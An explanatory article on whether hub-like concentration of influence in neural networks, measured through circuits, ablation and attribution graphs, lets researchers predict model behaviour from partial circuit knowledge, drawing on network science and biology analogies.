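# Hub-like structure in neural networks and predicting behaviour from partial circuit knowledge

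## What are hubs, modules and circuits in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple parts, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes the result on. One can draw it as a graph, with a node for each part and an edge wherever one part influences a later one. In network science, the general study of such graphs, a hub is a node with far more connections than most. Airports are the usual example. In *The architecture of complex weighted networks*, Barrat, Barthélémy and colleagues counted the direct connections among 3,880 airports. The average airport had 9.7 connections, and the best connected had 318.

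Some neural networks also seem to route much of their computation through a few heavily connected parts. That would matter to anyone who has to judge a network without understanding all of it. Today that includes everyone, because a large language model has billions of adjustable weights and researchers can explain only fragments of what those weights do. If the fragments they understand are the hubs, perhaps they can predict how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Whether they can depends a good deal on what "hub" means, and people often use it and related terms (sparse, concentrated, modular, bottlenecked) as if they meant the same thing.

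### The transformer as a graph

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Every token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons that transforms the information at a single position. Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

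$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's heads and MLP block added. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.)

Whatever layer 1 adds is therefore still in the sum when layer 40 reads it, unless something in between has cancelled it out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this connection with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix a later layer reads through and the matrix an earlier layer writes through. This product measures how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up, however many layers lie between them. So the graph has an edge from each part to every part in every later layer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*,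 counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

A list of possible edges gives little information about hubs, though. In every transformer, even before training, a head in the first layer can reach everything above it and a head in the last layer can reach almost nothing. Training changes how much travels along each edge. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have tens of thousands, so two heads may write to separate subspaces and never interact. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found such narrow channels in use. Early layers write features into subspaces of very few dimensions (three, in one GPT-2 example), and later layers read them out.

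Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a channel because it does no processing of its own. Graphs of transformers normally leave it out and show only the influence it carries, so it doesn't appear as a hub even though every part of the model uses it.

### What counts as a node

Heads and MLP blocks are large nodes. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so learning that a block matters is not very informative. Individual neurons are a finer unit, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of both cats and cars. In a graph, such a neuron might look like a hub only because it has several unrelated functions, and someone who had only seen it respond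 to cats would predict its effects badly.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it assigns the concepts to overlapping combinations of neurons. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs all five. When the inputs are nearly always active, it does best by keeping two and dropping the others. When each input is zero nine times out of ten, it can represent more than two along overlapping directions, because the inputs are rarely active at the same time. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Noise during training could also produce polysemantic neurons, and Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every concept.

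Hence the search for *features*: directions in the space of a network's activations (the numbers its parts output on a given input) that each stand, ideally, for one concept. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, an auxiliary network that takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a much longer list $z$ of mostly zeros, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. Its training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

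where $D$ is the rebuilding step. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activation, and people label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A *transcoder* applies the same trick to a computation instead of a state: it receives an MLP block's input and has to reproduce the block's output through a few active features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of all later ones. With features as nodes, researchers can draw an *attribution graph*, which shows for one prompt how strongly the active features influence each other and the output.

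Features come from a fitting procedure, which affects any count of hubs. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. A larger SAE may split one "bank" feature into a feature for investment banks and another for river banks, so a single hub could become two nodes that are not hubs. Fitted features also reproduce the model's computation imperfectly. When researchers replaced the output of every MLP block in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoder output, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

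### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a very small one in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. It continues repeated text, so given A B C A B, it predicts C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer, called an *induction head*, uses that information to attend to C and raises its probability. Someone who knows only about these two heads has partial circuit knowledge, and can predict how the model will continue repeated strings that are new to the model.

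Bigger models don't give up their circuits so easily, and researchers have to intervene on them. One of the examples that Conmy and colleagues use is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with 18 or something higher, and not with 17 or lower. Let the metric $M$ be the probability the model gives to the valid endings minus the probability it gives to the invalid ones. The researcher then *ablates* some set of parts $S$, which means removing them or replacing their activations while the rest of the network runs as usual, and computes

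$$\text{effect of } S = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on a different prompt, here a sentence whose opening year gives no reason to avoid any particular ending. Replacing activations in this way is called *activation patching*. Conmy and colleagues prefer the swap between prompts because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cite other researchers' argument that zeros and averages push activations too far from values the network could actually produce.

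The ACDC algorithm starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, cutting every edge whose replacement changes the model's output by less than a threshold. On the task with the years, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. However, the circuit found always depends on the choice of graph, prompts, metric and replacement. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it used swapped activations as replacements but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

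To test a candidate circuit, a researcher can ablate it and see whether the behaviour disappears (necessity), or ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). If the full model scores 0.8 on the metric and the circuit alone scores 0.6, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.75. *Faithfulness* is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, though some researchers reserve the word for circuits that pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They add that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, since many behaviours have redundant pathways. The parts outside the circuit may well handle edge cases, where good predictions are most useful.

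### Degree, participation ratio and modularity

The *degree* of a node is its number of edges. In a directed graph one counts incoming and outgoing edges separately. The *weighted degree*, or strength, is the sum of the weights on those edges:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}.$$

A node's strength is not always proportional to its degree. Among airports, strength grows roughly as the 1.5th power of degree, so large airports handle even more traffic than their number of routes suggests. Among co-authors of physics papers, Barrat and colleagues found that strength was almost exactly proportional to degree. In a neural network, a feature with a thousand weak edges is a hub by degree but perhaps not by strength. Its degree also depends on how weak an edge must be before the researcher stops counting it. Unlike the number of seats on a flight, influence in a network can be negative, so a sensible total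 uses absolute values. Otherwise, a feature's strong positive and negative influences could cancel out and make its strength seem close to zero.

To describe how evenly influence spreads over a whole graph, give each node (or each edge) a mass $m_i$, its total influence, and compute the *participation ratio*:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}.$$

The ratio gives an effective number of participants. Ten nodes with equal masses give 10. If one node has mass 91 and the other nine have mass 1 each, the ratio is 10,000/8,290, or about 1.2. Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues use the reciprocal in *Characterization and Modeling of weighted networks*. The "disparity" of a node's edges, $\sum_j (w_{ij}/s_i)^2$, is about $1/k$ when all $k$ edges carry similar weight, and near $1/n$ when a small number $n$ of them dominate.

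A low participation ratio can hide a large share of influence spread across many nodes. If one node holds half of all the influence and a thousand nodes share the other half equally, the ratio is about 4. But the top four nodes carry barely more than 50% of the influence, so someone who understands only those four has missed half of the computation. This happens because the formula squares each node's share of the influence, so the many small shares hardly affect the result. The ratio's meaning also depends on the size of the graph. A ratio of 50 means that influence is very concentrated in a graph of ten thousand nodes, but not at all concentrated in a graph of sixty.

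*Modularity* is the degree to which a graph splits into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. "Few" needs a standard of comparison, and Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, takes the number of edges one would expect if they fell at random among nodes with the same degrees. For a given division into groups, Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write

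$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of edges in the graph, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. Take two triangles and join them with one edge. The graph has 7 edges. Each triangle has 3 edges inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. So each triangle contributes $3/7 - (7/14)^2 = 5/28$, and $Q = 5/14$, or about 0.36. Without the joining edge $Q$ would be 0.5. Putting all six nodes in a single group gives 0.

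A $Q$ of 0.36 means little on its own. A ring of twelve nodes has no distinct groups, yet dividing it into three arcs of four nodes gives a $Q$ of 0.42, higher than for the triangles. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that a modularity value is meaningful only in comparison with random graphs of the same size, which can score high by chance. They also show that a search for the division with the highest $Q$ can miss small groups. In a ring of 30 tight clusters of five nodes each, keeping the clusters separate gives 0.876 and merging them in neighbouring pairs gives 0.888, so the search wrongly merges them.

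### Sparse, concentrated, modular, bottlenecked

A graph is *sparse* if it has few of the edges it could have. The ring of twelve nodes has 12 edges out of a possible 66, and it has no hub, since every node has exactly two neighbours. (The "sparse" in sparse autoencoder refers to something else, the small number of features active at one time.)

*Concentration* is how unequally influence is distributed. Consider twelve nodes again, now connected by all 66 possible edges, with the 11 edges at one node each a hundred times stronger than the others. Those 11 edges carry 95% of the total weight. The graph is as dense as possible, but it still has a very large hub by weighted degree.

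The two triangles illustrate *modularity*. They form two clear groups, and they have no hub because no node has more than three edges.

A *bottleneck* is a node or edge that every route between two regions has to use. For example, two groups of ten nodes, each with every possible internal edge, might be connected only through one extra node that has a single edge to each group. That node has degree two, the lowest in the graph, but deleting it separates the groups. Barrat and colleagues note that a low-degree node can also be a crucial bridge in a transport network, and they mention *betweenness*, the number of shortest paths that run through a node, as the measure that identifies such bridges. The hub in the dense twelve-node graph is not a bottleneck, because all the other nodes are directly connected to each other.

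A single attention head or MLP block in a transformer can hardly be a strict bottleneck, because information can always bypass it through the residual stream. At most, one head or block might happen to carry most of the influence. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream "bottleneck activations" in a different sense, meaning that it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it, about a hundred times fewer in the middle of a 50-layer model.

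### Three things one might predict

Someone who knows part of the circuit for the task with the years could, for example, try to predict how far the metric will fall if a given head is ablated. Barez and colleagues propose scoring such predictions by the correlation between estimated and measured effects across many inputs. A high score is evidence that the graph describes the computation correctly, but the researcher may have already studied all of those inputs.

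Predicting the output on a similar new input is a different task. "The siege lasted from 1642 to 16" has the same form as the prompts used to find the circuit, and someone with a correct account of the circuit should predict 43 or later. But someone who knows nothing about the network's internals would also guess a later year after reading a hundred of the model's answers about wars. Barez and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's usefulness by how much more accurately people predict held-out behaviour with it than without it.

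The model may also be given unfamiliar kinds of input, such as dates in words, a list of kings in reverse order, or a story about time travel. It might use the same circuit on these, a different one, or some mixture. High faithfulness on sentences about wars doesn't show which, because faithfulness is an average over prompts that the researcher chose. Barez and colleagues nonetheless count safety guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons to study mechanisms. Guesses from past behaviour are also weakest on such inputs, so knowledge of the model's internals would add the most there.

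## Why might hubs let someone predict a network they only partly understand?

Suppose that ten of a network's thousand nodes do most of the work behind some output, and a researcher has figured out what those ten do. The other 990 are still a mystery, but together they can't move the output very far. So the researcher can add up what the ten contribute, ignore the rest and expect to be nearly right. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

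1. The output is a sum of contributions from the nodes.
2. A few nodes account for most of the variation in that sum.
3. The researcher can work out what those few nodes will contribute on a new input.
4. So the researcher's only error is the contribution of the remaining nodes, which is small.

This argument relies on concentration. It doesn't require the graph to be sparse or modular, or the hubs to be bottlenecks.

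The assumption about sums is close to true inside a single layer. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a layer's weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices. This turns the layer's output into a sum over separate units, so changing one unit's activation changes only that unit's term. To test a circuit, they leave the highest-ranked units unchanged and set every other unit to its average activation, which is more or less an experimental test of the concentration argument. The assumption is less accurate across layers because later nodes take earlier nodes' outputs as input, so changing an early node also changes later terms.

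### A worked example

Take a score that is the sum of 1,000 independent contributions, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and let the total have a variance of 100. If the score is positive the model answers yes, and if it is negative the model answers no. The researcher knows the contributions of ten nodes exactly, on every input, and predicts the sign of their sum. If those ten make up a share $f$ of the variance, then

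$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}.$$

So the researcher's success depends on how the variance is spread. Here are three cases, with each node's variance as its mass in the participation ratio:

| How the variance is spread | Participation ratio | Share explained by the top ten nodes | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nodes have 9 each, 990 share the other 10 | 12 | 90% | 90% |
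| One node has 50, 999 share the other 50 | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| All 1,000 nodes have 0.1 each | 1,000 | 1% | 53% |

A researcher who understands 1% of the nodes predicts the right answer nine times out of ten if the network has ten hubs, but barely more often than a coin flip would if all the nodes are equal. With equal nodes, the researcher would have to understand 900 of them to do as well. Predictions are much worse with one giant node than with ten hubs, because half of the variance is scattered over small nodes. The participation ratio is still lower with one giant node because that half barely affects it.

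How concentrated a network looks also depends on which quantity is used as mass. In the ten-hub case, each hub's contribution has a standard deviation of 3, and each other node's has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adding up standard deviations instead of variances gives the hubs only 23% of the total and a participation ratio of about 168. The hubs still usually determine the sign, because the 990 small contributions are independent and mostly cancel out. A graph that shows only absolute influence could therefore make this network look much less predictable than it is.

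The errors also cluster where the hubs' sum is close to zero. On about 8% of inputs the sum is within one point of zero, and the prediction is right only about 56% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the sum is 9.5 (one standard deviation). The researcher therefore knows which predictions to distrust, provided that the rest of the network keeps behaving as it did before.

### How the example breaks

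Hubs may not allow equally good predictions on a new kind of input. Suppose that on such inputs the remainder's variance rises from 10 to 90 while the hubs' variance stays at 90. The hubs then account for half the total variance, down from 90%, and sign accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. The researcher is also overconfident. When the hubs' sum is 9.5, the prediction is right 84% of the time, but the researcher still thinks it is right 99.9% of the time.

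A ninefold increase can occur without any of the 990 small nodes contributing more than before. If their contributions were independent on the old inputs, a pairwise correlation of just 0.008 on the new ones is enough, because the contributions then cancel out less. Further work on the hubs would not reveal this change. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence on inputs in its definition of an accurate interpretation. A simplified program is accurate only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, on which it must match the network with high probability.

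Suppose the remainder stays the same, but the network also has a gate, an unknown node that reverses the known part of the score on 20% of inputs. In a model that rates film reviews, the gate might be a feature for sarcasm. The researcher is right about 90% of the time on ordinary inputs and 10% of the time on reversed ones, or 74% overall. The gate may add nothing to the score itself, because it only flips the sign of what other nodes add, so a ranking of nodes by their direct contributions would put it last. The participation ratio is still 12. If a new domain switches the gate on for every input, the researcher will be wrong about 90% of the time.

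Attribution graphs are not well suited to finding such gates. In a joint review of circuit research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The review also lists suppressive edges as an open problem, because a graph explains why the model did what it did but not why it didn't do something else. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of trying to understand networks completely, argues more broadly that being sure of any answer about a network requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter used to hope that good heuristic arguments could be enough instead, but became less optimistic because of self-repair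 (later parts compensating for an ablated one) and negative heads (attention heads that push against the answer other heads favour).

The example also assumed that the researcher knows what the hubs will contribute. But a hub may only relay content that earlier nodes computed. For example, an attention head might copy an answer from the middle of a prompt to the end, where the model outputs it. Ablating the head would ruin the output, so the head would look extremely important. But even a perfect understanding of how the head copies wouldn't be enough to predict which answer it will copy.

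How much the hubs help depends on whether the prediction is made while the model runs or beforehand. Someone who can read the ten hubs' activations during the run still gets the sign right 90% of the time. Someone who has only the prompt and knows nothing about the upstream nodes gets it right 50% of the time. If they understand enough of the upstream nodes to predict half of the hubs' variance, they get it right 73% of the time. Each further step upstream can add another error, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that small errors in separate components can compound. If a researcher's descriptions of ten successive steps each fail on 2% of inputs, the whole chain can fail on as many as 20%.

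### When every path crosses the hubs

The stronger version of the argument makes the hubs a bottleneck. If every path from the input to the output crosses a small set of nodes, and $b$ is their joint state, then

$$\text{output} = g(b)$$

for some function $g$. Two inputs that put those nodes in the same state must produce the same output, however different the inputs look. There is no remainder any more. Nor can a hidden gate respond to the input behind the researcher's back, because its signal would have to pass through the same nodes.

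The researcher still needs to know $g$, and to predict from the prompt they also need to know what determines $b$. The bottleneck must also be small to be useful. Every transformer has a large one, the residual stream at all token positions after any given layer, which determines everything computed later. But it contains hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, too many for anyone to read. A few heads or MLP blocks would be much more convenient, but the residual stream bypasses them. That leaves a remainder, so the researcher must again argue that the effect is concentrated in those components.

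Biologists have a similar theorem for networks with feedback loops. A *feedback vertex set* is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no loops. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* explains that observing these nodes gives complete information about the system's trajectory. Holding them at their values in one of the system's stable states drives all the other nodes into that state. This requires knowing the wiring diagram but, under mild conditions, not the strengths of the connections.

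In *Controlling Cell Fate Specification System by Key Genes Determined from Network Structure*, Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues (2018) tried to control the fate of cells in sea squirt embryos through a few key genes. Their map of the genes that decide what tissue a cell becomes had 92 factors and 328 links, and removing five of the factors would break every loop. The team forced each of the five up or down, in all 32 combinations, and switched on marker genes for six of the embryo's seven tissues, all but muscle. When they controlled only four of the five, the results varied from embryo to embryo, so knowing most of the key factors was not nearly as good as knowing all of them. One explanation they offer for the missing muscle is that the map left out something that matters for it. Earlier work had found such a factor, which the mother deposits in the egg.

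This result is impressive, but its implications for neural networks are limited. The theorem guaranteed that each combination would lead to one outcome, but the team had to do the experiment to find out which. Also, a transformer has no loops while it computes a single token, so its feedback vertex set is empty. The theorem then reduces to the already known fact that the input determines the output.

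The most informative nodes needn't be hubs. The review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes how a well-chosen subset of "sensor" nodes can reveal the state of all the others, but not if a necessary sensor is left out. Even with the right sensors, measurement noise makes the result uncertain, according to *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015). On the related problem of controlling a whole network, *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that the nodes someone would have to steer from outside tend not to be hubs. The number of hubs also doesn't determine how many nodes one has to watch. *Impact of Clustering on the Observability and Controllability of Complex Networks* (2026) found that scale-free networks, which have a few very highly connected nodes, require watching fewer nodes when they are more clustered.

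Sometimes a few nodes are informative because the whole network is tightly coupled, so each node's activity partly reflects what the others are doing. This is a different source of predictability from concentration in a few hubs. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* forecast 30 seconds ahead when a roundworm would switch between kinds of movement, even though the test worms shared as few as eight identified neurons with the worms used to build the model. But when the model used a single neuron, its quality depended heavily on which one.

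### Removing hubs as an analogy

Ablating a node in a neural network resembles the old network science exercise of deleting hubs to see what breaks. In yeast, deleting the gene for a highly connected protein is more likely to kill the cell than deleting the gene for a poorly connected one. The natural explanation is that hubs keep the network connected.

The idea that hubs are essential because they hold the network together turned out to be wrong, or at least unsupported. Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested it on six maps of the yeast network. Removing hubs did break up most of the maps. But removing essential proteins (those yeast can't live without) did no more damage to connectivity than removing the same number of nonessential proteins with similar degrees. Degree was also a better predictor of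 whether a protein was essential than betweenness, although betweenness better measures how much a node connects the rest of the network. They concluded that most essential hubs are essential because they belong to dense groups of proteins that share a vital function. Among hubs outside those groups, only 13–35% were essential, almost as low as the average for all proteins.

He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed another explanation, that about 3% of interactions are vital and hubs are more likely to take part in one because they have more interactions. Zotenko and colleagues also rejected this, because proteins that share partners tend to be alike in whether they are essential, even when they don't interact. So researchers had a solid correlation between hubs and lethal deletions, and at least three explanations for it. Similarly, a large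 effect in an ablation experiment on a neural network shows that a node matters but not why. The node may be a relay, a member of an important module or the place where the model makes a decision, and each would lead to different predictions about new inputs.

A hub in a protein interaction network isn't always a bottleneck. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* shows two hypothetical networks with 14 proteins and 15 links each, identical except for three links. Deleting the same hub cuts off the output completely in one but not in the other.

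I wouldn't lean on the analogy any further than that.

The yeast maps mostly record which proteins touch or belong to the same complex, without the direction, strength or sign that edges have in a neural network. The residual stream also keeps a transformer connected no matter what one ablates. Most importantly, the yeast experiments test whether the cell survives, while predicting a model's behaviour means saying what the intact model will do.

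### The complexity objection

Some critics think that looking for important parts is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, with "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and on this view researchers shouldn't expect to forecast a model's behaviour by tracking its neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.

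In the worked example, the 990 small nodes represent the countless weak connections. Ignoring them is harmless as long as they act independently, but a tiny correlation between them was enough to lower the researcher's accuracy by 15 percentage points. The objection therefore has force, though researchers can measure how the rest of the network acts, and this may differ from one behaviour to the next. The compression argument seems weaker, because it counts against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, and predicting one yes-or-no answer takes much less. The point about edge cases still holds, since a researcher who knows only the hubs predicts worst when the hubs nearly balance.

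Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite as evidence a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the nodes behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those nodes did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which looks a lot like a remainder that grows on new inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual parts.

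Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who wrote the opening section of the joint review of circuit research, accept the comparison with complex systems but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that living things are complex too, yet biologists can predict the course of diseases and design medicines using a mix of models at different levels. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. But Potts also conceded that interpretability did not yet have a success story in AI safety. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of tasks on which it can test whether its methods help.

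Biology offers examples of good predictions from incomplete knowledge, but they fit poorly with the argument from hubs. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined a 48-parameter model of cell signalling that members of the team had earlier fitted to 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model made tight predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. They then considered measuring the parameters individually instead. One of the predictions depended on 24 parameters. For about 18 of these, guessing that one parameter to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured precisely.

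The model predicted well because the fit had constrained its overall behaviour, and understanding nearly all of its parts would not have been enough. A few combinations of parameters dominated the behaviour of this model and of the 16 others that Gutenkunst and colleagues examined, but those combinations involved almost all of the parameters. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* speculates that many complex systems have no clean division between details that matter and details that don't. If neural networks are like this, researchers would need to look for an influential direction across many nodes, which a list of the most influential nodes could miss.

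The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the measured wiring of 64 cell types. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons or the absolute strength of their connections, so they set these 734 unknown numbers by training versions of the model to detect motion. They used no recordings of neural activity in the training. Together, the trained models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types with a known answer.

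However, they knew the connections and lacked only their strengths, whereas someone with partial circuit knowledge is usually missing nodes and edges too. They also tested the method on small artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. The median correlation between the predicted and real activity of individual neurons was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Sparsity helped because it leaves fewer unknown weights for training to get wrong, but the experiment did not vary how concentrated the influence was.

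## How concentrated is influence in graphs of learned features?

The argument from hubs depends on a few nodes carrying most of the influence. Researchers can check this on real models, mainly with attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that later studies build on.

### Building an attribution graph

A language model should complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To study this prompt, the researcher first replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, in which around a hundred features are active per token. The transcoder's errors can build up from layer to layer, so the researcher measures the difference between each approximate output and the real one on this prompt and adds it back as a constant. The modified model then produces exactly the original output on this prompt,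 but not necessarily on others.

Next, the researcher freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each token, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Both keep the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. Once they are fixed, a feature's direct effect on the input to any later feature is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

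$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt, added up over every route that doesn't pass through another feature.

Features also act indirectly, through other features. To include this, the researcher takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total going into its target, so that each edge becomes a share of the target's input. Suppose that "Austin" receives +6 from a "Texas" feature, +3 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from a "Dallas" feature. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the "Texas" feature gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. That is almost as much as "Texas" has, even though the direct edge from "Dallas" is the weakest. If a matrix $P$ holds all the shares, the influence over paths of every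 length is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I.$$

In the last step, pruning, the researcher ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the total, normally 80%. A similar rule then removes weak edges. Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Nodes on the same path get credit for the same influence, so the nodes that hold 80% of the influence don't necessarily explain 80% of the output. In the example, most of the 0.58 for "Dallas" is also part of the 0.6 for "Texas".

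### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention hides some of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part of what an induction head does. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice questions. The graph led back to the letter of the correct option without showing how the model determined that the option was correct. So a head that determines where the model attends could have a large influence without ever appearing as a hub.

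The constants the researcher added back appear in the graph as *error nodes*. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace what caused it or say what it represents. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace the model's refusal to its origin. They suspect this happened because the prompt was so unlike typical text. If so, the graphs are least complete on unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs where people most need them.

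Two scores measure how much of the graph the features account for. *Completeness* is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features instead of errors, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. *Replacement* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Replacement is stricter because a path with even one error node doesn't count. On one prompt about patents, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

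To test whether influence in the graph matches what happens in the model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between graph influence and measured effect was 0.72. This is good support for the rankings, although the attention patterns stayed frozen in these tests too. One layer after a disturbance, the original model and its replacement changed in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

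### A few dozen nodes, or a few hundred

The size of a pruned graph depends heavily on the cutoff, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice of thresholds arbitrary. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, they got anything from 27 to 236 nodes:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Average influence of each node added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | 0.36% |
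| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.12% |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.05% |

The last column is calculated from the others, treating the cutoffs as exact shares. The top 27 nodes average seven times as much influence as the next 28, and about 50 times as much as the 99 that take the graph from 90% to 95%. Given these numbers, the participation ratio is at most about 54, which it would reach if the nodes within each row had equal influence. It could be much lower, since one or two nodes might account for most of the influence of the top 27. Influence on this prompt is clearly concentrated, but accounting for 95% of it would require understanding more than 200 nodes.

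Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built graphs for many factual prompts with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The graphs typically had 600 to 5,000 nodes, and 200 to 700 features were enough to keep 95% of the influence, though the Dallas prompt needed 1,182. The participation ratio is therefore at most about 220 for the smallest of these sets and 780 for the largest. However, the graphs had already been pruned once, with an 80% cutoff. If both rounds count influence in the same way, the remaining features hold only about 76% of the original total.

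So the graphs are moderately concentrated, with dozens or hundreds of nodes to understand. Researchers reduce that number by merging features with similar roles into *supernodes*. Birardi and Paulo's method sorts 458 of the Dallas features into eight supernodes, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". An annotator had previously picked out about 20 features by hand and grouped them into five supernodes. The automatic version has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the manual one. Merging makes any graph look more concentrated, because a few large nodes replace many small ones, but it helps with prediction only if the merged features also act together on new inputs.

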